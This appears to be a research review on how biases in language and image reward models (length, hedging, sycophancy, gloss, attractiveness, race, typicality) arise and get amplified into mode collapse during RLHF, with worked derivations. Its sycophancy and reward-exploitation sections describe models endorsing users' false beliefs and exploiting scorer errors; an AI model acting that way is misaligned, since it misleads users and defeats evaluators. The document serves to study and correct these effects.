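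The test would also need two controls for b_v. The first would replace it with a random vector of the same length, which would alter the reward just as much without targeting any bias. The second would use a vector that points towards FLUX's average picture, to test whether b_v mainly keeps the generator close to its original output. If either vector preserved variety as well as b_v does, the benefit could not come from removing the gloss bias in particular. The test should also measure variety over many pictures for each prompt as well as across prompts, and over several training runs, since Chen and colleagues list a single random seed and their tables give no margins of error.

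## Audits of reward models: which biases they have and where these come from

The hypothesis depends first on reward models having biases. Researchers test for these with audits, in which they change one attribute of an output, keep the rest the same, and measure how much the score changes. If a padded answer scores higher than a concise one with the same reasoning and conclusion, the reward model is responding to length.

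Auditors have to hold content fixed because good answers differ from bad ones in many ways at once. A raw correlation between score and length, for example, may only reflect that thorough answers are longer. A change in score is a bias only if the true reward would not change in the same way. Some auditors check this with questions that have known answers, and others ask people to judge the same pairs. A few assume which output is better, which makes their results harder to interpret.

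### Language reward models

Length is a long-suspected bias in reward models. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that length correlated with the preference labels in reward models' training data. The 2025 study exaggerated one feature of an answer at a time, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and compared the reward model's choices with people's. Across all the features, its choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

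Developers have since tried to train the length bias out. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked how well this had worked. They audited four recent reward models, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, along with an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

The length test used grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be made longer and stay correct. Each problem came with an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words) and a padded rewrite of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded. The table gives these rates and the results of two further tests.

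| Reward model | Short correct solution beats incorrect one | Padded correct solution beats incorrect one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
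| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |

DeBERTa shows the classic bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but chose the correct one 84% of the time when padding made it longer. The four newer models were biased against longer solutions, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Padding may also have made the solutions worse, which could justify a lower score, but not one that puts a correct solution below an incorrect one.

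In the same study, all five models gave higher scores to longer answers on average on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. These raw correlations can mislead, because they make the four newer models appear to share DeBERTa's bias.

To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Adding this hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. On maths questions, the newer models also scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged one at least 94% of the time, although some doubt would have been appropriate.

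The test of agreement with the user covered only questions that the reward model could otherwise get right. It added a wrong suggestion to the user's message and had the reward model score that suggestion against the correct answer. The correct answer should always score higher, but the best of the five models scored the wrong suggestion higher 24% of the time, and the worst 63%.

Reward models can also be biased by the position of the correct answer. When it moved between options A, B, C and D, DeBERTa's accuracy on maths questions varied widely (a standard deviation of 28 points), while Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. This bias distorts multiple-choice scores but has little obvious bearing on variety in open-ended writing.

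Reward models may favour the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under ten language models. They then tested whether answers that were unusually probable under one model, compared with the other nine, also got higher scores from five reward models. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37). If this is a bias, optimising a generator against any of the five could push it towards the same style. However, the test did not hold content fixed, so the answers in that style may have scored higher because they were better.

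### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without retraining. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer computes the score from that. To find the direction in which the hidden state encodes length, they averaged the hidden states of padded solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and rescaled the result to length one. They then removed whatever part of each new hidden state h lay along this direction p:

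$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The final layer scores what is left, so the score can no longer depend on that direction. Accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B, with almost no change on short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is also a success because its high accuracy had come from length rather than an ability to check the maths.

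A similar correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging in the four newer models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%, whereas it fell to 69.3% with the length correction. Position bias shrank in some models and barely changed in others.

The correction worked poorly on agreement with the user. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths questions, it raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. It also cut useful agreement, where the user's suggestion is right and the reward model would otherwise have erred, from 96% to 28%. This is probably because good and bad agreement have similar representations in the hidden state. A simple classifier trained to separate them scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored at least 0.84 for padded and short solutions. Fein and colleagues expect a single correction to work poorly on model style too,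 because style is closely tied to content.

This matters for testing the hypothesis, which predicts that removing a bias will preserve variety. Researchers can now correct the biases for length and hedging while leaving the rest of the reward model almost intact, but they can't yet change the biases for agreement and style without changing much else.

### Answers of similar quality

Open-ended prompts pose a different problem, because many answers may be about equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 such prompts and compared the average ratings with the scores of six highly ranked reward models. The scores tracked the ratings less closely when they compared only answers of similar quality (after removing those with unusually high or low ratings) or only the answers people disagreed about most. Jiang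 and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, and that training then overvalues one of them.

Random error alone would produce some of the first drop. Suppose a score is the true quality plus noise of equal variance. The two then have a correlation of 0.71. If we keep only answers whose quality varies a quarter as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the reward model is exactly as good as before. So the result doesn't establish a bias. But it does identify where a bias could do most harm, since small leftover preferences can decide the ranking when quality is nearly equal, and GRPO magnifies small gaps. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the same paper's evidence that language models give homogeneous answers, but their critique doesn't cover the reward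 models.)

### Image reward models

Researchers have found several biases in image reward models besides the gloss bias of HPS-v2.1. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for bias by race and gender. They used three collections of matched pictures, in which the people differ in race or gender while the pose, setting or occupation stays similar. They scored each set against the same prompt and used regression to estimate how much race, gender and their combination shifted the score.

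HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts containing words such as "dishonest", so the ranking didn't come from associating White faces with praise. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture shows what the text describes, did show that association. It ranked pictures of White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

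Gender effects were strongest for occupations. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do. Men's faces also scored higher in many mostly female occupations, but women's faces did not score higher in mostly male ones. Some of the matched pictures also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, but the rankings were consistent across the collections.

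Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, used an image model to edit 100 photographs of faces. They strengthened or weakened 40 attributes one at a time, from bushy eyebrows to attractiveness, which produced 16,000 pictures. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five preference-trained reward models: 0.68 for HPS-v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for the newer HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. In the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30.

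An edit meant to make a face more "attractive" may also make it younger or add make-up, if those features accompany the label in the editing model's training data. The result therefore concerns a cluster of features rather than attractiveness alone. HPSv3 scores also had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels on unedited photographs, so the result isn't just an artefact of editing.

Gloss could not easily explain the near-identical faces in the FLUX experiment. HPS-v2.1 has a separate bias towards attractive, oval and slim faces, which might explain them because it could narrow the range of faces directly.

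Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that reward models give lower scores to richly detailed pictures. They took 800 short prompts, had a language model expand them with details of style and texture, and made pictures from both versions with six generators. The pictures from the expanded prompts scored lower on CLIP and on all the preference-trained models they tried. The drop was often tiny. For FLUX pictures, the HPS score fell from 0.279 to 0.278 and PickScore from 22.02 to 21.90.

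Ba and colleagues treat any such drop as an error because they assume that the richer picture is better. A predictor of aesthetic ratings supported this assumption, but they did not have people judge the pairs. Yet when they compared rich pictures with pictures that users had preferred in an older dataset, HPS scored the rich picture higher 72% of the time and PickScore did so 75% of the time. A newer generator had made the rich pictures, so their better overall quality may have outweighed a small penalty for detail. At most, the evidence supports a slight bias against detail when the pictures come from the same generator.

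### Where the biases come from

A reward model can pick up a bias from the people who compare outputs, the outputs they compare, the pretrained network it is built on, or the loss function used to train it. The evidence is stronger for some of these sources than for others.

Mannering and colleagues tested annotators' taste directly by asking 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Comparing only these two removes differences in image quality. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked them to judge only fidelity and quality (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. This difference fits the low figure for ImageReward, whose instructions to annotators stressed fidelity and a match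 with the prompt.

The instructions given to annotators also help define the true reward. When annotators are told to rate only picture quality, giving a higher score for attractiveness is an error, and the annotators were already making it.

The study also included two controls to test whether the reward models' bias came from human annotators. CLIP, the starting point for PickScore and HPS-v2.1, did not have the attractiveness bias, so preference training probably added it. The other control, a predictor of aesthetic ratings, is less useful because it was also trained on human judgements. The study's 47 participants had not labelled the reward models' training data, so the link between their judgements and the models' bias is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

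*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traced the biases it studied to differences between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data of widely used reward models. Retraining the models on pairs designed to counter these biases reduced the average mismatch with human preferences by 6.9%.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) kept the better answer in each pair, rewrote the worse one to contain a superficial feature that the reward model overrated, and retrained the model on these pairs. This reduced bias more than retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data did. New comparisons can therefore change a bias, but this doesn't prove that the old comparisons caused it, because retraining might also override a bias from pretraining. The overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found is tentative evidence that preference data can cause a bias, since the length bias seems to have reversed after developers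 changed the data.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides the best test of whether biases come from the pretrained network. It found that existing reward models built on Meta's Llama systematically favoured different values in their scores than those built on Google's Gemma. The same differences appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to words before they were turned into reward models. The study then trained new reward models on different base models, holding the source and amount of preference data constant, and the differences persisted. Better preference data alone may therefore not remove such a bias.

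Racial bias in image reward models may have a similar origin, though nobody has run the equivalent experiment. In the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, CLIP, which has had no preference training, generally ranked pictures of Black people last. A reward model built on CLIP therefore starts out with a racial ranking. HPS, one such model, ranks pictures of Asian people last, so the later training must have changed the order. Abdel Magid and colleagues list the generators, prompts, annotators and model design as possible sources, but did not separate their effects.

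The case for the training loss rests mainly on an argument. Ba and colleagues point out that CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and they approximate its score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t) + I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Here v is the picture and t is the text. I(t) is the information in the text, I(v;t) is the information that the picture and the text share, and I(v|t) is the information in the picture that the text doesn't mention. Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all of them and nothing else. The score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. If we add 12 units of unmentioned detail to the picture, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.5, although the picture still shows everything in the text. The formula is a heuristic and isn't derived from CLIP's loss.

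Their remedy was a new loss with a target that stops rising once a picture contains everything in the text. The resulting reward model scored the rich picture highest 100% of the time. But they also changed the data, adding 360,000 rich pictures that all came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and always carried the top label, so the model could have learned to recognise that generator's pictures. Training on the new data with the old loss would show how much the new loss contributes.

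### Whether optimisation exploits the biases

An audit tests a reward model on outputs that the auditor selected or made, but a generator in training may rarely produce such outputs, or may find another way to raise the score. Fein and colleagues, for example, had a small language model write 64 solutions to each of 807 maths problems, then selected the one that each reward model scored highest. AllenAI-Llama-8B had lost 25 points on padded solutions, but its scores on these ordinary solutions had almost no relation to length (a correlation of 0.03). Removing its length direction left the accuracy of the selected solutions almost unchanged, at 71.3% against 71.5%. DeBERTa's scores did tend to rise with length (a correlation of 0.30), and the same correction raised its accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%.

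Training can even push a generator in the opposite direction to the bias an audit found in its reward model. In the audit by Ba and colleagues, PickScore gave slightly lower scores to detailed pictures, but when they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on PickScore, its pictures became more detailed, with distorted colours and styles.

The predictions are more accurate for faces. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS-v2.1 and a smaller face generator on PickScore. In both cases, the faces became younger, more often female, and more attractive according to a network trained to rate them. The attractiveness ratings also varied less, though partly because they were nearing the top of their scale.

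They also optimised pictures for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", using a method that adjusts the random noise a picture starts from and leaves the generator unchanged. With the generator PixArt-α, the bias overrode the prompt, and average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

Mannering and colleagues devised a correction that adjusts each score for the face's predicted attractiveness. For HPSv3 scores of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, it cut the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. They applied the correction only to finished pictures. To test whether it helps preserve the variety of faces, researchers could fine-tune one generator on the original score and another on the corrected score.

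Abdel Magid and colleagues come closest to tracing a bias from the audit to a loss of variety. They searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, a Black woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor, then adjusted the noise to raise the reward. When the reward came from HPS, an automatic classifier labelled the person as White in 89% of the pictures that had originally shown someone of another race. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. HPS and ImageReward, which had most clearly ranked White people highest in the audit, thus caused the largest shifts, and in the direction expected from the audit.

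Optimising for PickScore instead made pictures more sexualised, and the share that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Raising the reward explains the drift towards White faces better than disturbance to the starting noise alone. These generators already tend to draw White people, and the unusual starting noise may have been fragile, so any disturbance could have returned the pictures to that default. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the reward instead, pictures of Black, Latino and Asian people mostly kept their race. The method still differs from preference training, because it raises the score of one picture at a time and never changes the probabilities that the generator assigns to different kinds of picture.

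## How optimisation amplifies a small bias

Many of the biases that auditors have measured are small, but they can still matter if optimisation amplifies them, which is the second link of the hypothesis. A short calculation proves this link and gives the size of the effect in the idealised case where the tuned model reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

### How fast a trait spreads

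The exact solution depends on β only through the exponent r/β, so it is convenient to measure optimisation pressure by 1/β. At zero pressure, the tuned model π is the reference model. As the pressure rises, each output's log-probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d \log \pi(y \mid x)}{d(1/\beta)} = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$$

Outputs that score above the model's current average gain probability, and the rest lose it. Now let g(y) be 1 if an output has some trait, such as gloss, and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of g is the share of glossy outputs. Multiplying both sides by g(y)π(y|x) and adding up over all outputs gives

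$$\frac{d\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(g, r)$$

The trait's share changes at a rate equal to the covariance between trait and reward under the current model. If the share is p, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(g, r) = p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last bracket is the gap in average reward between outputs with the trait and outputs without it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and zero when every output has the trait or none does. So a bias can only act on traits in which the model's outputs already vary. A reward model may wildly overrate oil paintings, but this makes no difference on a prompt for which the generator never produces one.

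Covariances also add, so if the proxy reward is the true reward plus a bias, the trait's rate of change is its covariance with the true reward plus its covariance with the bias. A trait that people mildly dislike will therefore spread if the bias in its favour is larger than the dislike. Random error contributes little to this sum while many different outputs share the trait, because the errors mostly cancel in the average. They no longer cancel once a handful of outputs have most of the probability.

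### A style with a 10% share

Suppose that 10% of a generator's pictures have a certain style, and that the reward model gives this style an undeserved bonus of 0.1. All else is equal. The exact solution multiplies the odds of the style by e to the power 0.1/β:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times e^{0.1/\beta}$$

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of the style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
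| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.1 means that the style wins 52.5% of comparisons between otherwise equal pictures. Few people would notice such a slight imbalance in the training data, yet at β = 0.02 it gives the style almost the whole output. Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so a bias is small or large only in relation to the penalty. (A deserved bonus of the same size would be amplified just as much.)

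A favoured style that starts out rare needs stronger optimisation to become common. If it starts at one picture in 10,000, it reaches only 1.5% at β = 0.02, but 69% at β = 0.01. In practice it may never become that common, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model happens to produce during training.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a bonus of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.1 if the pictures' rewards don't otherwise differ. In a large group where a share p of the pictures gets the bonus, the gap in advantage between pictures with and without it is 1/√(p(1 − p)), or 3.3 when p is 10%. Other differences in reward would weaken the effect.

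The same algebra limits how much variety one such bias can remove. Every picture in the favoured style gets the same multiplier, so the proportions among those pictures don't change. If the reference model's glossy pictures show a wide range of faces, the tuned model's pictures will too, even when 94% of them are glossy.

A bonus for gloss narrows the range of faces only if gloss and faces were already correlated. Suppose that one type of face appears in 60% of glossy portraits and 20% of the others. As in the example, 10% of portraits are glossy at first and gloss adds 0.1 to the reward. The face type's share of all portraits then rises from 24% to 38% at β = 0.05 and 58% at β = 0.02, although the reward does not depend on the face. It cannot exceed 60%, the type's share among glossy portraits.

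Several biases together can have a much larger effect. If three unrelated traits each appear in 10% of pictures and each earn a bonus of 0.1, only one picture in a thousand has all three at first, but 84% do at β = 0.02. HPS-v2.1 overrates gloss, attractiveness and certain face shapes, so this compounding could plausibly explain how modest biases led to the nearly identical portraits in the FLUX experiment.

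### A test on sycophancy

The best worked-out application concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. (In 2025 this led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.) Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ask when reinforcement learning from human feedback makes it worse. They write β for what is 1/β here. In this report's notation, their main theorem is

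$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)$$

where g is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief. This gives the total change and not the rate, and the covariance is under the reference model. Researchers can therefore estimate it before any training, from the reference model's own answers and their scores.

The theorem implies that sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers dominate each average, so the group with the lower average reward can become more common instead.

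For example, suppose that half of a model's answers correct the user and score 1.0. The other half agree with the user, and of these, 95% score 0.5 and 5% score 2.0. The agreeing answers average only 0.575, so light training makes the model less sycophantic. Once β falls below about 0.37, however, the few high-scoring answers gain enough weight to push sycophancy above its starting level. Someone who compared only the average scores would have expected it to fall. Tuning on PickScore made pictures more detailed, even though the reward model scored detailed pictures slightly lower on average. A similar effect might explain this, but nobody has checked.

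Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the annotators. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create it, so they average the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer over these pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices exactly, the learned reward favours agreement on average whenever the mean log-odds is positive. If the formula fits imperfectly, the mean has to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.

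Agreement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. If it wins nine pairs in ten by 55 to 45 but loses the tenth by 95 to 5, the average is about −0.11, and the reward model learns to score correction higher. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to pick the answer that shares it.

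The experiments used factual questions that included a user's mistake, such as a wrong answer suggested tentatively. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128. On 30–40% of the questions, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?"

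They then split the questions by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-n sampling to a model's ordinary answers. As n grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. This is partly true by construction, because best-of-n selects whatever the reward model scores highly. But the gap was measured on answers that a different model had written on request, so the test does show that it carries over to ordinary answers.

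The evidence on training itself is weaker. A model tuned with PPO was more sycophantic than the same model before that stage, but this comparison pooled all the questions. On most questions the measured gap favoured correction, so the overall rise must depend on how large the gaps were, how often the model was undecided, or something outside the theory. A stronger test would be to train several models to different values of β and compare each question's change in sycophancy with the predicted change.

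### Subtracting the amplification

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction from the same theory. It looks for the model closest in KL divergence to the normally tuned one, among all models that are no more sycophantic than the reference model. The solution turns out to be ordinary training with a penalty λ subtracted from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\,r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{\,r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right)$$

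In the style example, the two averages are e to the power 0.1/β and 1, so λ is 0.1. This penalty exactly cancels the undeserved bonus, and the style returns to 10%. λ would still be 0.1 if the style had deserved half of its bonus, because the rule keeps the trait at its original share regardless of what people want. That is reasonable for agreement with false beliefs, which never deserves a bonus, but less reasonable for gloss, which some people like in some pictures.

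A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalise, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not train a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

The penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so it preserves useful agreement, whereas Fein and colleagues could not remove the agreement bias from inside a reward model without also removing useful agreement. But someone has to know where the user is wrong, and training also needs an automatic detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model optimised against such a detector may learn to exploit its errors.

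### What the formula leaves out

The covariance rule assumes that a model can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others, but a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows how much sharing weights can matter.

The study used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. It trained language models to favour one side and saved versions of them during training. Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) underwent supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the chosen answers. GPT-4.1 mini also underwent direct preference optimisation (DPO), and Llama-3.1 also underwent reinforcement learning from preferences.

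The trained side came to dominate in every case, even where the original model had leaned the other way. Under supervised fine-tuning, this happened within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The shift spread to topics absent from training and to questions the models answered in their own words. These results fit the theory so far, but they don't test whether optimisation amplifies a small bias, because the preference for the trained side was unanimous in the standard runs.

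The other result is harder to reconcile with this account. Dierking and colleagues also explicitly told the models to answer from the opposite point of view. The original models did so reliably, so almost none of their answers took the trained side. With more training, the models increasingly took the trained side despite the instruction. For DPO and reinforcement learning, this shift was larger at smaller values of β for the same number of steps.

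The models that failed did so mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and another round of training on just that task restored much of the ability. The loss came later for free-form answers than for multiple-choice ones, and some models could still write an argument for a view after they had stopped choosing the option that matched it.

A bias can therefore spread beyond the prompts on which the model's outputs originally varied. Outputs must vary on some training prompts for the bias to grow, but because all prompts share the same weights, the change can affect other prompts too. This may have happened to the FLUX models that stopped producing black-and-white photographs on request. The untuned generator presumably produced few glossy colour pictures for such prompts, so the formula, applied to those prompts alone, would predict a slow change.

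Dierking and colleagues propose a remedy similar to the sycophancy penalty. The developer states how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises the reward while keeping the model close to those shares. In theory, this changes the balance between perspectives but not the best distribution of answers within each one. In their experiments, reward improved on one pair of values while the balance on another pair moved closer to its target.

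The formula also describes the point where training with a KL penalty converges, but many training runs use no such penalty and stop at an arbitrary step. In the simplest idealisation, the probability of each output can change freely and updates follow the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities. The number of steps then takes the place of 1/β, and the covariance rule holds throughout training. Real optimisers differ from this idealisation in ways that the rule cannot describe.

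Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper tests the framework empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines and proposes such measurements as common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. They would help in disputes over reward-model bias, where the only evidence offered that the reward favoured a trait is often that the trait became more common during training.

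### A bias towards typical text

A bonus for gloss narrows other attributes only indirectly, but a bias towards familiar text narrows all of them at once. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators systematically favour such text, as one would expect from findings in cognitive psychology. They call this typicality bias and report finding it in preference datasets. They argue that it plays a central role in mode collapse, which they say earlier work had attributed to the algorithms.

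A language model's own log-probability is a natural measure of how typical a text is. Suppose, then, that the learned reward is the true reward plus α times the reference model's log-probability:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Putting this into the exact solution gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

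because e to the power (α/β) log π_ref is just π_ref to the power α/β. Among answers with equal true reward, training therefore raises the reference distribution to the power 1 + α/β and rescales it. Any power above one makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

Suppose the reference model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, each probability is raised to the power of 3, giving 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 78%, 17% and 5%. Two independent answers would match 38% of the time before training and 64% after it. As with the style bonus, only the ratio to β matters, so a slight bias towards familiar answers is enough to produce this effect when the penalty is weak.

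Unlike the style bonus, this bias does not protect variety within the favoured group. Within both the glossy pictures and the sketches, it favours whatever the reference model already produced most. If the bias is large enough to matter, it directly provides the third link of the hypothesis.

The size of the typicality bias is hard to measure in preference data. Typical text is often better text, since mistakes and clumsy phrases tend to be improbable, so a fair estimate has to compare answers of equal quality. Length also complicates the estimate. Every extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer, so a typicality bonus based on that probability would favour short answers, whereas annotators have often favoured long ones.

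Annotators may not be the only source of the bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that reward models keep some of the preferences of the language models they are built on. Reward models could inherit a preference for probable text in the same way, and the algebra would not change.

Typicality bias also undermines one of this inquiry's initial predictions, that different reward models should cause collapse towards different outputs. If two reward models share this bias, each will push a generator towards the outputs it already produced most often. Collapse towards the same outputs under different rewards would then look like evidence against the bias hypothesis, even though the shared bias had caused it.

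### What a change of prompt can reveal

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, instead of just one answer. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, and more capable models gained more.

The stated probabilities may contribute little to this. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers at once, using simple questions with many valid answers. It measured coverage, the percentage of the possible answers that a model produced. The results below allowed up to 100 answers.

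| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| The same request, with probabilities added | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Adding probabilities to the plain request helped Llama slightly but hurt GPT-4o. The original prompt did worse than the plain request with both models. It places its instructions in the system message, which sets the model's general behaviour. A version that also placed its instructions there, but without probabilities, scored 83.0% with Llama and 76.3% with GPT-4o, so this placement seems to explain much of the shortfall. These questions test recall of known answers, so the ranking could differ for stories or jokes.

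The success of either prompt shows that tuned models keep more variety than their single answers suggest. A model that gives the same joke every time may still produce thirty others when asked for a list. In such cases, training has changed the default answer but left the alternatives accessible, though the models that Dierking and colleagues trained show that harder training can make some alternatives inaccessible.

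The variety gained by asking for a list is weaker evidence about why the default answers narrowed. A model writing a list can use its earlier answers to avoid repetition, but it can't do this across separate requests. Lists would therefore add variety whether the collapse came from typicality bias, another bias, or an accurate reward optimised too strongly. To isolate typicality bias, researchers would have to estimate α, subtract α log π_ref from the reward scores, and retrain the model at equal optimisation pressure. If typicality bias is the main cause, most of the variety should then survive in single answers without a special prompt.

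## Why training can narrow outputs even when the reward is right

The main theoretical objection to the hypothesis is that training can destroy variety even when the reward is unbiased. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues show that, under common settings, even a model that optimises the KL-penalised objective perfectly will have little variety in its outputs.

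### The odds between two outputs

In the exact solution, the constant Z is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when we divide one output's probability by another's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The odds after training are the odds before training, times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

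Suppose two answers are equally likely before training, and the true reward of one is 0.01 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the better answer only 50.25% of the time. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the trained model gives the better answer about 22,000 times as often as the other. With a reward gap of 0.1, the factor would be about 10⁴³.

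Even with accurate ratings, the joke-teller described earlier would need a strong enough KL penalty to keep its jokes varied. If the model starts out telling the joke rated 9.1 and each of the thirty rated 9.0 equally often, training raises the best joke's share from 3% to 8% with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, to 83% with β = 0.02 and to 99.9% with β = 0.01.

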